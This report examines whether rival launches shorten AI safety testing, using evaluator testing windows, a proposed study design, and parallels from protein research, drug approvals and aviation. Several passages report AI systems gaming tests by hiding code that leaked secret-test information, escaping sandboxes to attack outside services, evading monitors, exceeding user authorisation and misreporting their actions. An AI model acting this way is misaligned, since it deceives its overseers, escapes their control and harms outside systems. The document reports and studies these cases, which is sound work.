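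Testers had up to six months to test GPT-4. One person who knew that work said the tests had revealed dangerous capabilities two months in, according to Windows Central. If a danger takes two months to find, testers who have a week will probably miss it. However, GPT-4's testers were still learning how to test such a model, so today's testers might find the same danger sooner.

Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the fall in testing time. OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 also included work on improving the model, while the "days" are how long some testers had for their evaluations.

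The newspaper's claim about missing tests is more serious. OpenAI had committed to checking its models for misuse by fine-tuning them, which means training a copy of the model further on specialist data, such as biology, to see how much it could help someone make a weapon. But it had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but it gave no such results for newer models. Faster testing can't explain why these tests are missing. If OpenAI planned them for its newer models and then dropped them, it completed a smaller share of its planned tests, which is the most relevant measure of whether testing shrank. Its general commitment suggests that it planned these tests but doesn't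 prove that it did so for each model.

A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard required it to run fine-tuning tests.

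METR partly supported the critics after o3 came out. It wrote that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" using only simple agent software, and that more effort would probably produce higher scores, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own results and concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" danger threshold in any category. METR's comment is a named organisation's admission that a short test may underestimate a model, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's conclusion was wrong.

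The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. That pressure is constant and doesn't depend on any one launch. The investigation therefore supports the claim that testing time fell and suggests that competition was a cause, but it fits the idea that OpenAI hurried because it expected rivals to launch better than the idea that it was reacting to a surprise.

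### How long do outside evaluators get?

Most of the public figures come from system cards and METR's reports, which the blogger miclchen collected. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists the organisation's evaluations and notes which involved the developer.

Public information about testing is incomplete for some launches. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, covered a launch with no published tests. METR (2026) described its access to the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not say how long it had the model.

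In the table, AISI is the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests them for biological dangers.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time with the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Gap: recruitment began in August 2022, but length of access unknown | miclchen |
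| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About 10 weeks before launch, with changing versions | miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | METR | No company involvement; results came 44 days after launch | METR |
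| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unknown | Gap: no safety report at launch | Nolan |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing; access began 4 weeks before release | miclchen, METR |
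| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Less than 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Gap: exact time unknown; no formal assessment | miclchen |
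| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Gap: length of access unknown | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Gap: METR's list gives no length | METR |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic's system card |

The two figures for o3 may agree, since 15 working days make three weeks.

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5. The Financial Times published its investigation during that rise, but the two accounts can both be true because its reporting also covered OpenAI's own staff and other outside groups, whose time may have shrunk while METR's grew. AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to 8 days, then fell to 3 working days, though with so few figures a single model can reverse a trend.

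Most of the testing windows are shorter than the European code's standard of 20 business days. Of the known windows since o1, only METR's access to GPT-5 might have met that standard, and it is unclear whether that access continued until the release. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses.

The figures may also be unrepresentative, because developers and evaluators choose whether to publish how long access lasted, and for many outside evaluations they haven't. The only figure for Google is a vague one from 2024.

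Even a precisely stated testing period can overstate the time available for useful testing. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max begins on 4 November 2025, when it got access to an early checkpoint. It received a newer checkpoint on 7 November and learned on 11 November that this was the final version. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected all its reported results after that warning, except those it labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. It officially had two weeks, but only about two days to repeat its tests before sending OpenAI a draft on 14 November.

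Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and another two days later, but it gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. This is the clearest case in the table of an outside evaluator leaving work undone for lack of time. Anthropic launched the model within minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's plans affected Apollo's access.

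### Other reasons for short testing windows

Small updates may need less testing. METR had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it studied, so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it mainly had to check that the improvement was modest. It compared the models' "time horizons", meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was about 2 hours 40 minutes. Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, comparing it with Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already assessed that was at least as capable overall.

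This reasoning has a limit, because several small steps add up to a large one. Stronger models can also be harder to test. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when counting cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours when counting it as success. The cheating included hiding code in submissions that revealed information about secret tests. METR considered neither estimate robust and relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared. If models keep getting stronger and harder to test, testers will need more time to get a reliable result.

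Automation saves some of that time. To look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had a GPT-5-based monitor check 385 test runs. The monitor flagged 27, so METR's staff had to review only 7% of the runs by hand, and they confirmed cheating in 14. METR could also reuse a collection of 170 tasks, while the experts who began testing GPT-4 in 2022 had no such collection. Tools like these make OpenAI's defence plausible, although they help most with dangers that testers already know how to measure.

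More frequent releases can leave an evaluator less time to test each model. METR published one model evaluation report with a developer's involvement in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025. An evaluator with 120 working days a year for such tests could spend 40 days on each of three models, but only 20 on each of six. Competition may be why companies release more models, so it could shorten testing even if no single launch is the cause.

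Some outside safety work also no longer happens in the weeks before a release. METR carried out broader risk assessments in February and March 2026 and again from August to October. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, it argued that ordinary pre-release tests can't establish whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A longer testing window would not provide that access.

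Finally, a launch date may depend on investors or a conference. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round the month it released o3, although no source links the date to investors. The case for conferences is stronger, and a company's own event can create the same kind of deadline as a rival's. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference on 6 November 2023, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Faster, Cheaper GPT-4 Turbo*.

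### Safety reviews in *Musk v. OpenAI*

GPT-4 Turbo came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a for-profit business. Musk, who has a competing AI company, was seeking $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

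In recorded testimony, Mira Murati said Sam Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

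It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped safety review. Murati said it went through the board anyway, AI Directory reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, an expert on nonprofit governance told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo's facts were correct, so his answer is not further evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

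The court also heard about a 2022 test in which Microsoft quietly gave GPT-4 to Bing users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had cleared the model. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model itself did not pose a huge risk. But the test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

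No one has shown that a rival's launch caused either episode. Google did not announce Bard until February 2023, after the Indian test, and OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo at its own conference. Microsoft and OpenAI may still have wanted to stay ahead of their competitors. But if companies sometimes bypass or dispute safety reviews when no rival has just launched, a rival's launch may not be why they bypass one soon afterward.

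### How could a study separate these causes?

Each explanation for shorter testing would produce a different pattern. If the reason is that each release is a smaller step, testing windows should be short for minor updates but stay long for major ones. If evaluators have too many models to test, windows should shrink whether or not a rival has just launched. If developers are reacting to rivals, windows should be shorter after a rival's surprise launch than for similar models at other times.

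A study could look for that difference as follows:

1. Researchers decide which launches were surprises, using forecasts and press reports from before each launch. They do this without knowing how long anyone's tests lasted.
2. They separate models released within, say, 60 days of a rival's surprise launch from all other models.
3. They measure every testing window in the same way, preferably with the same outside evaluator.
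4. They compare the two groups, allowing for differences between companies, the general trend over time and the size of each update.

Researchers could measure an update's size by how much it improves on the company's previous model on a fixed set of benchmarks. Size matters because a company might answer a rival with a minor update that needs 10 days of testing, then release a major model months later after 30 days of testing. Without an adjustment for size, the rival's launch would seem to have cut testing by 20 days, although both models might have received all the testing they needed. But if the company released a smaller update because of the rival, adjusting for its size would hide part of the reaction. Researchers should therefore use the size the company had planned before the rival's launch, if they can find it.

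The second step has a similar problem. A company that responds to a rival's launch by testing for another 90 days would be counted in the comparison group, making testing at other times look longer. The researchers could instead select models that were already in testing on the day of the launch. But a model that spends 40 days in testing is twice as likely to be in testing on a given day as one that spends 20, so this method would include too many long windows. The best solution is to compare each window with the company's earlier plan for the same model, but companies and evaluators would have to share their records.

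Some launches would also be hard to classify. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks after Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to release generally, according to R&D World. The card may have surprised OpenAI, but it did not give most customers a new product to switch to.

Even a well-designed study would measure only how companies react to a rival's surprise launch. If companies always cut testing because they fear a rival, testing periods will be short with or without such a launch, and the difference may be small.

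### How many launches would the study need?

Testing windows vary for many reasons, so the study needs enough launches for the other differences to average out. For two groups of equal size, the number of launches needed in each is approximately

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely windows vary around their average, and δ (delta) is the cut in days that the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if launches had no effect, the study would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real cut of δ days four times out of five.

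If σ is 20 days, the study needs about 128 launches per group (2 · 7.84 · 400 / 49) to detect a 7-day cut, but only about 16 per group to detect a 20-day cut.

Five companies that each released six models a year and published every testing window would need more than eight years to reach 256 launches, even if exactly half of the models followed a surprise. Several companies may also react to the same launch, as they might have done with R1, so their windows wouldn't be fully independent evidence. If groups of five launches shared a surprise and their windows had a correlation of 0.2, the affected group would need 1.8 times as many launches, or about 230.

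A study that used a single evaluator would need fewer launches because one evaluator's testing windows vary less. The table contains eight METR windows with a usable length. They average 12 days, with a standard deviation of about 5, if o3 counts as 15 days and 10 business days count as two weeks. With that standard deviation, a study would need only about nine launches per group to detect a 7-day cut, but that cut would be more than half of METR's average window. Detecting a 2-day cut would still take about 98 launches per group.

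The same eight windows are too few to show whether R1's release shortened testing. METR had about 7 days each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which both came out within six weeks of R1, while the other six windows average almost 14 days. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 15 days less testing after R1 to about 2 days more, so the data are also consistent with no effect. METR had even less time with o1-preview, four months before R1.

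With five launches per group and a standard deviation of 20 days, a study would detect a real 7-day cut less than one time in ten. Failing to find an effect would therefore be almost no evidence that none exists. A statistically significant result would also be misleading, because the measured cut would have to be at least 25 days, more than three times the real one.

The cases of Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI are also not a random sample. Journalists and former employees are more likely to discuss a launch that went wrong than one that followed a month of unhurried testing, so a count of well-known cases would probably exaggerate how often companies rush.

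A single well-documented case can show that a launch shortened testing, but not how often this happens or by how many days a typical surprise launch shortens it.

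## What has been measured in other industries?

Economists have found that biologists racing to publish the shapes of proteins hurried most over the proteins that attracted the most competition, and produced worse results on them. Studies of drug approvals help separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of a rival. A study of software repairs suggests that competition can also improve safety.

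### The race to publish protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a complicated shape, and the first biologist to work out an important shape can expect a paper in a top journal. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. They analysed 20,434 proteins from 1993 to 2018, including only the first structure released for each.

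The archive records when a team X-rayed its protein crystal and when it submitted the finished structure. Its software also scores the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the proposed shape fits the data, and how many angles in the chain are implausible. Hill and Stein combined these scores into one quality index. Biologists can't manipulate the scores, which depend on how well a team did its work and not on how important the protein is.

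To find the proteins most likely to attract competition, Hill and Stein predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure in its first three years. They used only facts biologists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of papers already written about it. They then compared "high-potential" proteins, at the 90th percentile of these predictions, with "low-potential" ones at the 10th. Nearly 10% of the high-potential proteins had two or more teams close to publishing at the same time, compared with about 6% of the low-potential ones.

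Biologists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months, or 11%, sooner. Their quality was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower, enough to drop a typical structure to about the 25th percentile.

This is an anticipation effect, because the first team to release a structure had no earlier release by a rival to react to. The data can't show a reaction effect.

### Was competition the cause?

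Hill and Stein tested whether the gap in quality arises because important proteins are harder to work out. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only about 10%. Most of the gap also remained when they compared structures from the same lead researcher, so careless researchers choosing popular proteins can't be the main explanation. In that comparison, though, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

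The best evidence comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups have less reason to race, since they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for university and company labs. If high-potential proteins were just harder, both kinds of team should have had the same trouble with them. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, gives the change from low-potential to high-potential proteins.

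| | University and company labs | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The genomics groups took longer over the important proteins, while the other labs, which had reason to race, hurried. Quality fell for these proteins in both groups, perhaps because they are somewhat harder, but it fell much further in the other labs. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, since the genomics groups may also care a little about being first. However, the comparison assumes that hidden difficulties affect both groups equally, and the genomics groups usually worked on simpler, less studied proteins.

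The genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely wrote papers about their structures. Judged by working time alone, the teams under the least pressure would have looked the most rushed. Comparing testing windows between AI companies could mislead in the same way if the companies count different work as testing.

Hill and Stein found a similar pattern in human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a close race. Teams finished work on them about two months sooner, and quality was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports the same conclusion only if no other difference between human and non-human proteins affects quality. The human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler.

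Finally, Hill and Stein ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists each imagined a project. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others that a rival was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. But the threat of a rival lowered the biologists' score on a list of six checks, such as repeating key experiments, by only 3.4%, although some may not have wanted to admit they would cut more. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences gave similar results, but only about one in twelve of those contacted replied.

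### How much of this applies to AI?

Poor protein structures are expensive to fix. Other teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement to a structure took 3.1 years on average. These teams usually had to start again with a new crystal, which cost roughly $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

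An AI company can usually repair a released model quickly, without retraining it from scratch. For example, OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Quick repairs reduce the harm from a rushed release, but they may also tempt a company to test less beforehand. They help only with faults that someone notices, and they don't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

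AI models are also harder to score than protein structures. The Protein Data Bank runs the same checks on every structure, including old ones, while AI developers choose most of their own tests and often change them from one model to the next. Outsiders might not be able to tell if rushed AI models were worse by as much as rushed protein structures are.

Another difference is the number of competitors. Structural biologists work in many separate labs and are secretive about their projects, so a team often can't know whether it has a rival. There are only a few leading AI companies, and they know who their rivals are. One company's launch could therefore affect the others more than one lab's paper affects other labs. With so few companies, researchers will also never have 20,000 AI launches to compare.

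The lesson about rewards probably applies better to AI companies. Hill and Stein's model builds on the "Researcher's Dilemma" but gives the runner-up a share of the credit. Researchers in the model hurry more when the gap in credit between first and second place is larger. Some journals, such as *eLife*, have tried to narrow that gap by promising not to penalise a paper because a rival published similar work a few weeks or months earlier. AI companies have no equivalent of a journal editor to limit the advantage that customers can give the first company to launch.

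### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A fixed deadline can lower quality even without a rival. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. That deadline was later ten months for most drugs and six months for the most urgent ones.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues reported that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

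After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed "a whole bunch." KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). The risk was therefore about three times as high for the first group, down from nearly five times in the original figures. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be between 2 and 18 percentage points.

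*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) revisited the question with more years of data and more measures of safety. It found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs again had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. One possible reason, suggested by records from the FDA's advisory committees, is that officials close to a deadline spent too little time on the last stage of the review, when they settle a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks.

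The drugs themselves could also explain part of the pattern. Reviewers may leave doubtful cases until last, and those drugs would have more problems even if nobody hurried.

Regulators may also rush to meet informal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even without quotas or other explicit incentives. About 20% of approvals come in the December surges, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved in all these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs that regulators had rushed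 most. Christmas doesn't affect a drug's risk, so haste is a more likely explanation, although officials can still choose which applications to push through before the holiday.

Drug companies normally finish their main clinical trials before they apply for approval, so the approval deadline leaves less time to study the evidence but doesn't shorten the trials. OpenAI's testers had a similar problem with GPT-4o. An AI company could complete every planned test on the final model and still miss a danger because nobody had time to study the results properly, so even the share of planned tests completed would not reveal the problem.

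The effect is unlikely to be the same size in AI. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves, and it answers to Congress if its reviews are late. An AI company can postpone a launch without asking anyone, but it loses sales for every day it waits.

### Do software makers repair flaws faster when they have competitors?

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied how long software makers took to release patches, the updates that repair security flaws. The same flaw can affect several companies' products, and the researchers used differences in the number of companies affected to estimate the effect of competition. They found that companies released patches faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. Companies in other markets that shared the flaw had a similar effect.

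Direct rivals probably matter because customers can compare how quickly each company responds. Fear of losing customers explains the effect of companies in other markets less well. Those companies likely matter because a patch from any one company draws attackers' attention to the flaw, which makes unpatched products more dangerous to use.

More competition doesn't always have this effect. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, examined web browsers, which companies give away and fund with advertising. An earlier version of the paper, with data from 2009 to 2018, found that browser makers patched flaws faster when fewer companies dominated the market. The AI market also has a few large companies, and many people use their chatbots for free, so browsers may be more comparable to chatbots than the products in the study discussed above.

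Both studies measure repairs after release, so they can't show whether competition lengthens or shortens testing beforehand. Competition might push a company both to release a product too early and to repair it quickly. That may be acceptable for everyday faults in a chatbot, but it is much worse for dangers such as help with biological weapons, where a single use before the repair could do enormous harm.

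Customers can also see when a company releases a patch, but they can't see most of the testing before a launch, so competition is more likely to improve repair times than testing. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Customers could compare how quickly each company blocked it, although blocking one version may not stop the next.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

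In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing was still considering whether to respond with a completely new plane when American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets in July 2011. The airline also ordered 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally decided to offer. Boeing launched that version, the 737 MAX, the following month.

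The plane entered service in 2017, and two crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. An investigation by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found "repeated and serious failures" by Boeing and by the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that had approved the plane.

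The committee found that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, as quoted in The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*. But the committee rejected any single explanation for the crashes and also blamed failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and errors in government oversight, according to Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

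The 737 MAX is better evidence that a rival's product can change a company's plans than that it shortens testing. Boeing decided to build the plane just after the order from American Airlines, and an official inquiry named competition with Airbus as a source of pressure. But Boeing then spent almost six years developing the plane. The inquiry's finding doesn't establish how much longer Boeing would have tested it without the A320neo, or whether more time would have prevented or exposed the fault in MCAS.

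Boeing had only one major rival for planes of this kind, so one launch and one large order could change its strategy. A large business customer that switched AI suppliers might put similar pressure on the company it left. Most AI models reach the public without the government approval that a new airliner needs, so an AI company under pressure has one less check on its decisions, although that check failed in Boeing's case. An AI company can withdraw a faulty model within hours, but only once it recognises that the fault is serious, and regulators did not ground the 737 MAX until after the second crash.

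## Can a company hold a model back while rivals launch?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held AI models back in the second half of 2026, during a close race with each other. Most of these delays affected training. Clear evidence of extra safety testing before a release exists only for GPT-6 Astra.

### OpenAI's rule for careless rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company added this provision to its safety framework in April 2025.

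To weaken its safeguards under the full framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, with evidence for the comparison.

The case for the provision is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm once criminals can use another model that has none. But a second unprotected model can still add to the danger, for example if it has more users or is better at planning attacks. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

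The provision covers safeguards rather than the length of testing, but it could still save time because a company has to build and test each safeguard before release. A surprise launch alone isn't enough to trigger it. OpenAI has grounds for weakening its safeguards only if the rival's model lacks good ones, and confirming that takes time.

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions to this judgement.

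Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision on rivals the day after OpenAI published it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new framework as better organised than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If so, a company in a hurry could accept weaker evidence without using the provision on rivals.

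### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic worried that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" and the others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

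OpenAI's provision for competition applies after a rival has acted carelessly, while Anthropic gave up its promise in advance because it expected rivals not to stop. Anthropic's decision resembles the anticipation effect.

That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller defence of staying in the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices because competitors copy whatever attracts staff and customers, an effect he called the "Race to the Top". He opposed stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

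Amodei also conceded two points that weaken the argument. Being ahead speeds up the whole field, and a company that isn't in the lead can still influence the others, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as a race for safety. He considers this a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate.

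Anthropic's reasoning also assumes that rivals would continue at much the same speed. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described earlier, a credible commitment to go slower makes competitors slow down too. A promise is not very credible if a company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive, so Anthropic's decision probably made its future promises less useful for slowing rivals. But nobody has measured how much rivals would have slowed down if Anthropic had kept the promise and paused.

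### Do SB 53 and the European code set a minimum testing time?

California's SB 53, the law that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. It doesn't set a minimum number of days for testing. The European code's guideline of 20 business days comes closer to a minimum, but the code is voluntary.

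OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with both. Its tests and approvals before release are much the same as those in the Preparedness Framework, and it doesn't give a number of days for any of them.

The reporting rules make a small allowance for frequent launches. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its European reports on its most capable models, and it regards an update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

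SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a written promise to test for 20 days could become enforceable in California. That would make the promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason not to put it in writing. OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. A promise that appears only in the older document may therefore be harder to enforce.

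Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours making AI companies' safety frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors and public agencies to enforce them. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common while the industry lacks shared standards.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed this work in stages.

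OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

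OpenAI had a separate problem with Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

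OpenAI then slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It launched the model on 3 September, 27 days after its warning. The original launch date is unclear, but if it was later than 7 August, the delay was shorter than that. According to a White House official, OpenAI told the administration about the delay voluntarily, so this delay differs from those the US government requested or ordered. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in July, so customers could already buy a new model from OpenAI's main rival while OpenAI held Astra back.

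Some of OpenAI's safety work changed how it handled Astra internally. For example, staff could not use the model until it had passed a new set of behavioural tests. In these tests, Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when instructed to do so. OpenAI released the model anyway, with added monitoring, because in other tests it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

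The July incident is a more likely trigger for OpenAI's August pause than the company's written rules, although those rules may well explain the later restrictions on Astra. Fortune reported that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. But on 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in reinforcement learning as something it had already done. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, three days before OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level.

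OpenAI was also behind schedule in updating its safety framework. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. It released Astra just over two weeks later.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

Despite the new security measures, OpenAI's agents soon escaped from a sandbox again, on the weekend of 19 September, and the company paused training for a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The pause lasted 11 days. But OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Either the announcement came late or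 some of the work stopped for about a month.

During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a new standard that would require developers to document why any frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to be as rigorous as the safety arguments used in aviation or nuclear power.

In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched that month, after the update fell short in safety tests. The concerns were that it didn't reliably stay within what a user had authorised and didn't always report accurately what it had done. These faults matter most when an AI agent has access to someone's files or accounts.

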